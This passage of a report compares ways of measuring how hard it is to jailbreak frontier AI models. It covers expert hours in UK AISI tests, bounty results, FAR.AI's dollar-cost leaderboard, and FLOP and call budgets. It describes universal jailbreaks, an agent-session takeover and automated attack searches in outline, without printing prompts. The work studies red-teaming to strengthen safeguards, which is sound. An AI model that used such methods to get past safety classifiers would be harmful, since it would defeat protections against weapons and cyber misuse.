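UK AISI's text gives no number for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but it describes attacks on them as very fast, with times similar to those for less well-defended providers and categories. On Davies's figures, that would mean 10 to 30 minutes. The developer can't repair a copy that someone has already downloaded, so that copy will stay quick to jailbreak.

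Some companies let customers train a closed model further on their own data, or offer a version without certain safeguards. UK AISI warns that this may create vulnerabilities that are hard to fix. A jailbreak time measured on the ordinary chat product may not apply to these versions.

### Named models in 2025

The figures above are all for anonymous models. The published accounts from 2025 that cover named models describe what the testers found but not how long it took them.

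UK AISI's work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned the classifiers, which OpenAI retrained using the universal jailbreaks the team had found. Others concerned how the product was put together, which in some places let harmful material in or out unchecked. A team that tested only the model would have missed these. OpenAI also mentioned more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns on its biological safeguards. That figure is the testers' combined time, so it can't be compared with the 7 hours UK AISI needed to find one jailbreak.

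The tests of Anthropic's classifiers, on models including Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, also produced universal jailbreaks. One was serious enough that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. Anthropic reported the findings of UK AISI and CAISI together, so it is often unclear which institute found what. In its review of 2025, UK AISI counted dozens of vulnerabilities from its biosecurity work with the two companies.

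CAISI separately tested the security of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Its experts combined two software flaws they found with an attack on the AI agent, which let them take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Neither figure should be compared with jailbreaking times, because the first measures whether an outsider could turn the agent against its user and the second is a repair time.

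### Named models in 2026

The first exact time for a named model came with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including in long exchanges where the model acted as an agent, which is more than most definitions of a universal jailbreak require.

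OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. UK AISI could not check whether the final version stopped the attack, because the copy it received had a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies to a version from before the last changes. The public version might have taken longer to break, or the same attack might still have worked. OpenAI reported that its final configuration blocked every confirmed high-severity jailbreak from its other outside testers, but those were different attacks.

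Six hours is close to the 7 hours it took to jailbreak the best-protected system in the earlier comparison for biological misuse, and far more than the 10 minutes Davies gave for one model's less protected categories. This could mean that OpenAI had brought its cybersecurity safeguards up to the level that the strongest biological safeguards had reached a year earlier, but the tests differ too much to establish it. They involved different requests and possibly different companies, and UK AISI had another year of experience by the time it attacked GPT-5.5.

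The results for GPT-5.6 in July were less exact and less encouraging. UK AISI again tested the cybersecurity safeguards over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks in every round. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the team often developed these "within hours". Some worked for long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and the model seemed to lose no ability on public tests of offensive hacking. OpenAI reproduced and dealt with the specific jailbreaks before release, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

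This time OpenAI published what access the team had. UK AISI could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy, and real-time feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. An attacker without this information would probably have needed longer, but nobody has measured how much longer.

OpenAI called these its most robust safeguards yet, and said they blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier models' safeguards did. UK AISI's results don't contradict this, because a safeguard can stop far more ordinary misuse and still fail against a specialist team in an afternoon. But the results don't show that GPT-5.6 was harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.5, because "within hours" could mean two hours or ten, and OpenAI doesn't state what access UK AISI had in the earlier test.

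The only times for Claude Fable 5 come from CNAS: hours for single exchanges and days for longer tasks. Fable 5 looks about as weak as GPT-5.6 if only the first figure is reported, and much stronger if only the second is. The second is the better comparison because the two OpenAI tests covered long tasks as well as short ones, but the models still can't be ranked because access differed and the units are vague.

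Less information is public about newer models. In its account of the jailbreak testing for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI names the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and mentions four private red teams, but gives no result from UK AISI or CAISI. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, and only selected American organisations could use it. UK AISI might still test such a model later, but that would be too late for the developer to fix problems before launch. UK AISI's blog listed more than twenty posts between the GPT-5.5 test and late October 2026, and none of their titles announces a jailbreaking time for another named model.

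The table below collects the results. UK AISI ran the tests unless CAISI appears in the first column, and a blank cell means the detail is missing from the accounts cited here.

| Model | Date | Domain | Access | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of two unnamed systems | 2024–2025 | Biological | | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak using a publicly known attack |
| Second system, released six months later | 2024–2025 | Biological | | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak using a new attack |
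| One unnamed model, protected category | | Biological | | About 5 hours | Jailbreak |
| The same model, other categories | | Other harmful requests | | About 10 minutes | Jailbreak |
| Recent model from a stronger provider | | Biological | | About 5 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Recent model from a weaker provider | | Biological | | About 30 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
| Open-weight models | | | Full control of the model | Very fast, no figure | Universal jailbreaks |
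| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | May–August 2025 | Biological | Prototypes, less guarded models, policy, monitor's reasoning; bans off | | Universal jailbreaks; more than a dozen vulnerability reports |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (with CAISI) | 2025 | | Prototypes, unprotected models, documents, live classifier scores | | Universal jailbreaks; Anthropic restructured its safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Cyber | | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak on all requests supplied; final fix not verified |
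| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | | | Hours for single exchanges, days for longer tasks | Jailbreak that Anthropic does not count as universal |
| Claude Fable 5 (CAISI) | 2026 | Cyber | | | Safeguards extremely strong, according to Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Cyber | Policy wording, monitor's reasoning, live classifier feedback | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round |

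## Running public bounties and counting the hours

UK AISI's results depend on the skill of one small team, whereas a bounty lets many people attack the same model. Software companies have long used bounties to find security flaws, because the reward gives hackers a reason to report a flaw instead of exploiting it. According to Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty*, the company was already paying invited researchers for flaws in its released models when it announced its first bounty for universal jailbreaks. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) therefore slightly overstated the bounty's novelty when it reported that no tech company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers.

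### How a bounty works

Most of these programs require an application. About 800 people applied to Anthropic's 2024 program, and Sharma and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score the applicants' answers for effort, skill and ethics. The people they invited included university professors, full-time bounty hunters and newcomers, though most had some jailbreaking experience.

Every entrant received the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, worded so that they revealed nothing dangerous. Entrants had to find one method that got the model to answer all ten. They knew in outline how the system worked. They submitted the model's answers along with message numbers, which let the organisers retrieve the original exchanges and grade them again. The pass mark was half an unguarded model's score, the same as in Anthropic's later tests. Entrants then learned which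 answers had passed and could try once more. Anyone who got only some of the answers could earn a smaller prize.

The scores overstate what the attackers achieved, because the grading gave credit to some methods that would have been little use to an attacker. When Sharma and colleagues read the highest-scoring reports, they found that most had exploited the rubric. The answers were very long or addressed a more innocent version of the question, so they mentioned the right topics without explaining how to carry out the harmful task.

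The choice of questions matters too. Only four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. A universal jailbreak had to work on every question, so one or two very hard questions could determine whether anybody won.

### The 2024 prototype

In 2024, participants attacked a prototype system protecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over two months, 183 people were active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. They submitted 113 reports, and Anthropic paid $95,000. No report had passing answers to all ten questions, but nine reports had more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report had more than five passing answers.

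One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. An error in Anthropic's setup had let up to 128 tokens of an answer reach the user after the output classifier flagged it. The researchers did not count this report because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but someone judging a product should count such breaks, because a real attacker would not care which part had failed.

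The prototype was also far too strict for everyday use, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The much smaller increase in refusals, 0.38 percentage points, comes from a later version that nobody attacked in this bounty. The paper's abstract mentions both the 3,000 hours of testing and the 0.38-point increase, so a reader can easily assume they describe the same system.

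### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then opened a week-long public challenge. Entrants tried to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers to answer questions about chemical weapons, one at each of eight levels. They received automated feedback on whether an answer had passed, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. Anthropic noted that the feedback and the fixed classifiers made the task easier than a real attack. It offered no prize until the third day, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to clear all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

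No participant cleared every level in the first five days, but four did over the next two. Anthropic judged the method used by one of them, a team of two people, to be universal. It called another method borderline because the attacker had supplied parts of the last answer and had substantially changed the prompts for some other questions. The remaining two methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total, more than it had promised, so that all four participants were paid.

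Anthropic did not give a refusal rate for the challenge system. The improved chemical-weapons classifiers that it described in the same post added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. If the challenge used these or something similar, people broke a deployable system in less than a week, after failing for two months to break an earlier system that was impractical to deploy.

### The programs behind Constitutional Classifiers++

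Anthropic's next bounties were by invitation. The May 2025 bounty covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic then moved the participants to Claude Opus 4. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published results for four successive safeguard designs, including the earlier ones that protected these two models.

The rules changed for the last two designs to attract better attacks. The top prize rose from $25,000 to $35,000. Payments rose for universal jailbreaks and fell for partial ones, and each answer with at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail increased the payment by 5%. Entrants also received practice questions with the rubrics for grading them.

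People found four universal jailbreaks for the first design, which took an average of 27 hours each by their own account, and one for the second, which took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty found one for the third design, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and substantial effort. Nobody found one for the final design, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts. The closest method worked on more than five of the eight questions and took 30 hours to find.

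The final design received about 198,000 attempts, far fewer than the oldest, which makes the counts hard to compare. Entrants found about one universal jailbreak of the oldest design for every 174,000 attempts, so 198,000 attempts might not have produced one on that design either. Cunningham and colleagues therefore prefer to compare how often entrants found high-risk vulnerabilities. Entrants found about 19 per million attempts on the oldest design and 5 per million on the final one, though the latter rate comes from a single finding.

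The improvement for ordinary users is much clearer. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the final design refused 0.05% of requests, compared with 44% for the 2024 prototype.

The table below collects the figures. A blank cell means that the number is missing from the accounts cited here.

| System | Participants | Total hours | Attempts | Payouts | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
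|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 prototype | 183 active, 405 invited | About 4,720 | 113 reports | $95,000 | None | About 44% |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 339 who passed a level | About 3,700 | Over 300,000 | $55,000 | One, plus one borderline | |
| Oldest design in the 2026 paper | | | 695,000 | | Four | 0.073% |
| Second design | | | 226,000 | | One | 0.038% |
| Third design | | | 569,000 | Top prize $35,000 | None in the bounty, some by outside experts | 0.036% |
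| Final design | | 1,736 | 198,000 | Top prize $35,000 | None | 0.05% |

### OpenAI's biology bounties and the Fable 5 program

OpenAI has published the rules of its bounties but much less about what happened in them. In 2025, its *Bio Bug Bounty* for ChatGPT Agent offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got answers to ten biological and chemical questions from a clean chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty* kept the same prizes and required that the single prompt not set off moderation. This is sensible because a real attacker can lose their account over a flagged conversation. Testing began on 16 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025).

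In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions and limited the test to the model in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. A jailbreak that works on every question is easier to find when there are fewer of them, so a win would have meant somewhat less than in 2025. The program again offered the full prize only to the first winner. Other teams have little reason to continue once someone has won, so such a program may reveal one working method without showing how many others exist.

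In *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), dated 9 July, OpenAI made the program an ongoing private one and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The program covered GPT-5.6 and, until 27 July, GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prizes, how many people had entered or how long they had worked. The higher reward might mean that nobody had won, or only that OpenAI wanted to attract better attackers. The amount is not evidence of how long a universal jailbreak takes to find.

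Anthropic's HackerOne program for Fable 5 is closer to an ordinary channel for reporting bugs. Anthropic announced it on 30 June 2026, the day the export controls ended. Security researchers submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks, and the company reviews them. The announcement mentions no question list, prize or closing date. Anthropic planned to use its draft severity scale to decide how urgently to respond, and to have a team watch the main reporting channels around the clock. A program like this may bring in a dangerous jailbreak quickly, but it can't measure expert effort unless someone also records the hours of people who tried and found nothing.

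### Three meanings of "hours"

A bounty's organisers can report the total hours of everyone who took part, the hours worked by the person who succeeded, or the calendar time from the opening to the first break. People describe all three as the time it took to break a model, but the total hours can be a hundred times the successful person's hours.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the total by dividing the program into short, equal intervals and counting an entrant as working during any interval in which they sent at least one prompt. They asked 69 entrants how long they had worked and chose the interval length that best fitted the replies. This gave 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The familiar "over 3,000 hours" is the bottom of that range. The researchers told entrants that their survey payment did not depend on the hours they reported, but acknowledged that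 entrants might still have overstated their hours, which would make the total too high.

The length of the intervals makes a large difference to the total. If someone sends prompts at 10:02, 10:04 and 10:40 and spends the rest of the hour thinking, this counts as an hour's work with half-hour intervals, but only ten minutes with the five-minute intervals that Cunningham and colleagues used. Their 1,736 hours may therefore leave out much of the planning that people did between prompts. The discovery times in the same paper, such as the 30 hours for the final design, come from what the finders reported, so they are not directly comparable with that total.

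The total also depends on whose hours are counted. The 3,700 hours for the public challenge cover only the 339 people who passed at least one level. Anthropic reported in a footnote that all 13,960 users together spent over 10,000 hours and had more than 800,000 chats. Either total would be accurate, but leaving out people who never passed a level makes sense if the aim is to measure skilled effort.

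In a post that The Decoder (2025) quoted, Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, used the smaller total, announcing on 9 February that someone had cleared all eight levels after about 3,700 collective hours. This figure combines all participants' time, so it doesn't show how long one attacker needs. The challenge had been open for less than a week, so no one person could have spent more than about 170 hours on it. Anthropic has not published how long the winners worked.

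An invented example shows how a large total can hide a quick success. A 60-day bounty attracts 150 people, who together work 3,000 hours:

| Entrants | Hours each | Total hours | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 casual entrants | 4 | 400 | 0 |
| 45 regular entrants | 40 | 1,800 | 0 |
| 4 experts | 195 | 780 | 0 |
| 1 expert who joins on day 30 | 20 | 20 | 1 |

The last expert works five hours a day and succeeds on day 33. The company could accurately announce that testers found one universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, that it took them more than a month, or that one expert found it in 20 hours of work.

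The calendar time depends mostly on when this expert joined. If she had started on the first day, the model would have lasted four days with the same safeguards. The 3,000 hours probably include many repeats of the same failed idea.

Her 20 hours are the best evidence that a skilled person can break the model quickly, but they are also the fastest result among 150 people. Four other experts found nothing in 780 hours. Together, the five experts spent 800 hours and found one jailbreak, so another expert starting from scratch would probably need far more than 20. A reader judging the model would want both her time and the number of experts who failed, with their hours. Her 20 hours, with some allowance for luck, are the right figure to compare with UK AISI's 7, rather than the 3,000.

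The oldest design in the 2026 paper probably had a similar gap between the total hours spent per universal jailbreak and the hours reported by the people who found one. Cunningham and colleagues give no total hours for that design, but entrants attacking the final design averaged about 114 attempts an hour. At that pace, the 695,000 attempts on the oldest design would have taken about 6,000 hours, or 1,500 for each of the four universal jailbreaks, while the people who found them reported an average of 27 hours.

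### Who takes part and who stays away

Many entrants do not try for very long. Active participants in 2024 worked about 26 hours each on average, roughly as long as people later reported needing to break the oldest design in the 2026 paper. Some may have given up too soon, although the 2024 prototype was a different, much stricter system.

The money is also modest for skilled security work. Excluding almost $3,000 for completing surveys, Anthropic paid about $20 per estimated hour in 2024, and entrants who found nothing useful earned nothing. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that entrants might have found more powerful attacks with better incentives, especially as an answer earned its full reward once it had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The later bonuses for more detailed answers partly address this, but the third design in the 2026 paper shows that the problem is real,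 since experts outside the bounty broke a system that bounty entrants had failed to break.

Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed worrying gaps. This is a fair criticism of the headline result, but it applies less to the paper, which reports the partial successes, or to the prizes, which rewarded them.

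Confidentiality makes the results harder to check. Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, a standing bounty that pays up to $35,000 for biological jailbreaks, may say that they took part, but without permission they may not reveal the questions, the models they tested or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. OpenAI also requires a non-disclosure agreement. This secrecy helps keep working attacks from spreading, but it gives researchers who want to publish a reason not to take part, and outsiders have to rely on the company's account of what happened.

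A bounty does, however, bring in people who do not share one team's habits. A small group of specialists may keep returning to methods that have worked before and miss ideas that would occur to others. The 2024 entrants exposed a fault in the way Anthropic had connected the classifier to the model. In the public challenge, four participants got through all eight levels within two days of one another. The most successful approaches included several different kinds of attack, so blocking the first winner's method would not necessarily have stopped the other three.

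## Putting a price on automated attack searches

A program can send the same attacks to every model under the same settings, whereas expert teams learn from every test and no two bounties attract the same entrants. Automated attacks are also cheaper. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) describes manual red-teaming as useful for finding certain flaws but too expensive to scale up, and notes that people often miss unnatural-looking inputs that automated attacks find. Developers charge for each message to a model, so testers can add up the charges and report what a search cost.

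### Cost per candidate and chance of success

Suppose a program draws candidate jailbreaks at random from a large pool and tests them one at a time until one works. If testing a candidate costs *c* dollars and each has a probability *p* of working, the program tests 1/*p* candidates on average, so:

expected cost = *c* / *p*

If a test costs $1 and 2% of candidates work, finding one that works takes an average of 50 tests and costs $50. A developer can raise that cost by making each test more expensive or by reducing the share of candidates that work.

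The number of candidates an attacker needs can vary widely from the average by chance. In this example, about 18% of attackers would succeed within their first 10 candidates, and 13% would still not have succeeded after 100.

### The July 2026 leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard is the main published attempt to price jailbreaks of frontier models in this way. Timm and colleagues took the 67 building blocks in their toolkit mostly from research papers, code repositories and online communities. They adapted these because developers tend to block the exact wording of well-known attacks. The building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand. They sent all 1,500 to each model as ordinary chat messages, without giving the model tools or long tasks.

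| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert candidates | Average cost of each, random search | Estimated cost of finding one, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; biology over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; biology over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 in every domain |
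| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 in every domain |

FAR.AI's averages of $58 and $278 are its spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Multiplying each average by the number of jailbreaks gives total spending of about $3,650 for the random search on Grok and $5,000 for Gemini, or $3.65 and $5 per candidate. Dividing these per-candidate costs by the success rates of 6.3% and 1.8% returns the published averages, consistent with the simple rule.

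Most of the nearly fivefold gap between Grok and Gemini therefore comes from how often attacks worked, and only a little from the cost of testing them. The source of the gap is worth checking in any result given in dollars, because a developer that doubled its prices would double the cost of jailbreaking its model without improving the safeguards. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals for the attack success rates, using the same type of interval as FAR.AI, are roughly 5% to 8% for Grok and 1% to 3% for Gemini.

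Biology was the only domain in which no universal jailbreak was found for any model. One likely reason is that even the two weaker models, Grok and Gemini, had strong outer filters for biology. When the researchers sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak, Grok's system blocked more than 80% of the biology requests before the model generated an answer, and Gemini's blocked at least 97%. Neither system blocked any of the cyber requests at that stage. But FAR.AI's graders also missed more real jailbreaks in biology than in any other domain, so the result may make all four models look more secure than they are.

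FAR.AI promised to add new flagship models as developers released them, but on 11 November 2026 *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still named only the four models from July. It gives no price for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or any other model that came out in the autumn.

### From an average to the price of one jailbreak

FAR.AI's simple average answers a slightly odd question, since an attacker needs one universal jailbreak, not 63. The report's Appendix B estimates what someone with FAR.AI's toolkit would spend to find the first one. It assumes a thrifty attacker who tries each candidate on 8 requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the survivors on 103 requests in total. The attacker stops at the first candidate that passes the longer test. The estimate multiplies four quantities:

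cost = price per request × requests per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

A standard statistical calculation gives the figure of 103 requests. It is the smallest sample that would wrongly accept a method that works 75% of the time in at most 5% of tests, while accepting a method that works 85% of the time in at least 80% of tests. FAR.AI's own test was shorter, with 72 requests in each domain.

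The researchers estimate how many candidates the attacker would try from each candidate's chance of passing both tests. They first adjust its measured success rate, treating rates up to 50% as zero and rates above 90% as 100%. A candidate that worked on exactly 75% of requests then has a little over a one-in-three chance of passing the longer test, and one that worked on 80% is almost sure to pass. To get the average number tried, the researchers divide the number of candidates in the pool by the sum of the candidates' chances of passing both tests.

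In an invented example, a pool has 1,000 candidates, and each request costs 10 cents. Fifty candidates pass the short test, and 20 of those are universal.

1. Every candidate needs 8 requests, and the 5% that survive need another 95. The average is 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 requests, or about $1.28.
2. One candidate in 50 is universal, so the attacker tries 50 on average and spends about $64.
3. The researchers then compare the building blocks of the successful candidates. If any two of the 20 have a fifth of their combined blocks in common, the correction is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, and the estimate rises to $306.

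Without the short test, the attacker would send 103 requests for every candidate and spend about $2,470. FAR.AI's real estimates also rise without it, to between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini, leaving out biology.

The correction for near-duplicates is the most debatable step. Timm and colleagues are right that ten versions of one trick expose a model less than ten different tricks do. But someone drawing at random from the pool in the example would still find one of the 20 universal jailbreaks after about 50 tries, however similar they were, so the correction raises the estimate above what that attacker would spend on average. It makes more sense as an allowance for fragility, because a developer who blocks the shared trick disables all ten versions at once, and an attacker with slightly different tools might never have found it.

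The two pricing methods can give different answers about where a model is weakest. FAR.AI's announcement priced Grok's cyber domain at $24, the lowest price it mentioned, but in Appendix B cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed, at $206. This is probably because the random search found many closely related cyber jailbreaks. A price quoted from the leaderboard is therefore ambiguous unless it comes with the calculation behind it.

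Neither calculation includes the work of building the toolkit, replacing banned accounts or recognising which answers are good. FAR.AI acknowledges that its prices are not market prices.

### What "over $14,200" means

When no candidate works, the simple rule divides by zero and gives an infinite price. FAR.AI instead uses a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work. An attacker would then have to try at least 334 on average to find one that works, and the cost of trying them gives a lower bound on the price.

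This lower bound applies to the average attacker's cost, so Timm and colleagues overstate it when they describe it as 95% confidence that an attacker "will have to spend at least $14.2k". If 3 candidates in 1,000 worked, about a quarter of attackers would find one within their first 100 tries, for less than a third of the average cost.

The bound also rises with the size of the search, so the $14,200 partly reflects how long FAR.AI kept looking. If FAR.AI had tested 2,000 random candidates and still found nothing, its bound would have doubled, even though the model would have been no stronger.

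The $14,200 bound is also puzzling because it is the same for all four models, whose prices differ, and for attackers who use the short test and those who don't. The published formula alone would not produce this, since an attacker who drops bad candidates after 8 requests should pay far less for failures than one who always sends 103. If $14,200 is the cost of running the full test every time, the bound for an attacker who uses the short test would be nearer $1,100. That is still well above any of the prices at which Grok and Gemini failed, so Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would still rank highest.

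The size of the cost gap between models is much less certain than their ranking. FAR.AI gets its figure of more than a hundredfold by comparing Grok's simple average of $58 with a bound from the other calculation. When all the figures come from Appendix B, $14,200 is 139 times the cost for Grok's cheapest domain but only 24 times the cost for Gemini's most expensive one. For an attacker who skips the short test, those ratios fall to about 20 and 2.3. All these ratios are minimums, because the true cost for the two strongest models may be far higher, or no jailbreak in the pool may work on them.

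### How much the assumptions matter

Timm and colleagues recalculated the prices, changing one assumption at a time. The length of the short test had the largest effect. Gemini's median price across the five domains was $285 with a 3-request test, $393 with the standard 8 requests, $979 with 30, and $3,300 with no short test. Grok's rose from $122 to $925.

The margin in the longer test matters almost as much. Detecting smaller differences from the 75% threshold takes more requests, from 21 to 441 across the range the researchers tried, and costs rose roughly in proportion. Surprisingly, raising the threshold, which makes the definition of a universal jailbreak stricter, lowered the estimated price, because a higher threshold takes fewer requests to confirm and fewer candidates reach the expensive test.

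Under every setting, Grok was the cheapest to jailbreak and Gemini the second cheapest, while the cost for the other two models could only be bounded. The ranking is therefore much safer to quote than the dollar figures or FAR.AI's labels. FAR.AI calls safeguards weak if a jailbreak costs less than $500, moderate up to $5,000, and strong above that. On this scale, Gemini's cyber safeguards are moderate against an attacker who uses the short test and strong against one who doesn't, even though FAR.AI had found universal jailbreaks that beat them.

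These checks test only the assumptions in the calculation. They all use results from the same attacks, so they can't show whether another toolkit would rank the models differently.

### What an expert added

On Grok, 77% of the hand-built candidates were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the rates were 46% and 1.8%. The hand-built candidates were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

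The red-teamer had to spread the 500 candidates evenly across the same 23 basic strategies and did not tailor them to any model. The red-teamer's advantage came from knowing which additions usually help and leaving out the rest. Success rates for the two sets of candidates followed almost the same pattern across models and domains (a rank correlation of 0.93), which suggests that the red-teamer was exploiting the same weaknesses that random search had already found, but more effectively.

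The published prices cover only random search. With success rates this high, an expert would spend very little on messages, and the main expense would be the expert's time, which FAR.AI did not price. Money can replace hours as a measure of effort only when choosing which attacks to run takes little thought.

The count for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at zero regardless of expertise. But FAR.AI fixed all of its prompts in advance, so it excluded adaptive attacks, which use the result of each prompt to revise the next. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the strongest models, where fixed ones tend to stop making progress. They excluded adaptive attacks because running a separate search for so many candidates and requests would have cost too much. The excluded methods include the automated technique that UK AISI announced in February 2026.

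FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6, but UK AISI's team, which had inside information and could adapt to what it saw, had found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. FAR.AI's result shows that GPT-5.6 resists recombined public techniques, which is a real achievement given how badly two of its competitors did, but it doesn't measure the cost of an attack like UK AISI's.

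### Counting computation

Prices change and depend on the seller, so some researchers instead count FLOPs, the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) add up the operations performed by the target model, any second model that helps write the attack, and the model that grades the answers. Running a model takes about 2 × *N* × *L* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *L* is the length of the text in tokens. Their main measure is the average computation spent per request by the time an attack has succeeded on half of the requests.

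The researchers tested ten small models whose weights anyone can download, and the models' safety ranking depended on the measure used. Attacks using ready-made templates succeeded within ten attempts on 90% of requests for a version of Tulu 3 and 86% for Qwen3-4B, which makes Qwen3-4B look slightly safer. But Tulu 3 looks safer when measured by computation, since reaching the halfway point took 25.7 trillion operations for Tulu 3 and 21.2 trillion for Qwen3-4B.

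The ranking of attacks also depended on the measure. Against a larger Qwen2.5 model, an attack that used a second model to improve its prompts succeeded slightly more often than the templates (97% against 94%), but it needed about 70% more computation to reach the halfway point.

Part of the advantage for bigger models comes from measuring attacks by computation. Tulu 3 has about twice as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, so each of its replies takes about twice the computation, and a larger total doesn't necessarily mean that it resisted more attempts. The same problem affects the paper's most striking result about size, which is that one attack that needs access to a model's internal calculations took 20 times as much computation on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest. The largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest, so most of that increase would have appeared even if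 the attack had needed no extra steps.

Outsiders usually can't count the operations for a closed model such as Fable 5, because developers don't publish how large their models are. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested no closed frontier models. Counting operations also leaves out work that someone else has already done. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), which uses the same unit, concedes that looking up a ready-made jailbreak would count as zero operations. By this measure, finding the public jailbreak that beat the first system in UK AISI's comparison would have taken zero operations.

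### Counting calls to the target

Another option is to give every attack the same number of calls, meaning messages to the target model, and count how many requests each attack gets the model to answer. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that calls are the one resource every outside attacker must use, that anyone can count them even on a closed model, and that too many may get an account suspended. It compares 11 published attacks, most of them with up to 100 calls per request.

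The number of calls allowed changed which attack succeeded more often. On a small Llama model, an attack that used a second model to refine its prompts succeeded on 60.5% of requests within 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for one that tried random variations. Within 100 calls, the random variations succeeded on 96% of requests and the refined prompts on 91.5%.

The choice of attack also changed which model looked harder to jailbreak. With 100 calls, random variations worked on 54.5% of requests to GPT-4o and 71% of requests to one of OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models. The refining attack worked on 85% of requests to GPT-4o but only 22.5% of those to the gpt-oss model.

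A limit on calls to the target model doesn't count work done on the attacker's own computer. In He and colleagues' comparison, the attack that needed the fewest calls, about four per request, used a second model to rewrite its prompts repeatedly before sending anything. It would suit someone worried about being banned much better than someone paying for the rewriting.

These percentages also don't measure universal jailbreaks. He and colleagues let an attack use a different prompt for each request and counted a request as unlocked if any attempt worked. An attack could therefore unlock 90% of the requests without producing one jailbreak that worked on 90% of them. *Risk Under Pressure* has the same limitation.

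The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, covers newer models than FAR.AI's leaderboard and reports some results for a single attempt, the smallest possible budget. In tests of safeguards against chemical misuse, one attempt succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 44% for Neon and 13% for Astra. In a hundred attempts, it would be nearly 100% for Neon and about 76% for Astra. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that blocks one version of an attack will often block the next, so nobody can calculate the cost of a jailbreak from the single-attempt figure.

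### OpenAI's 700,000 GPU-hours

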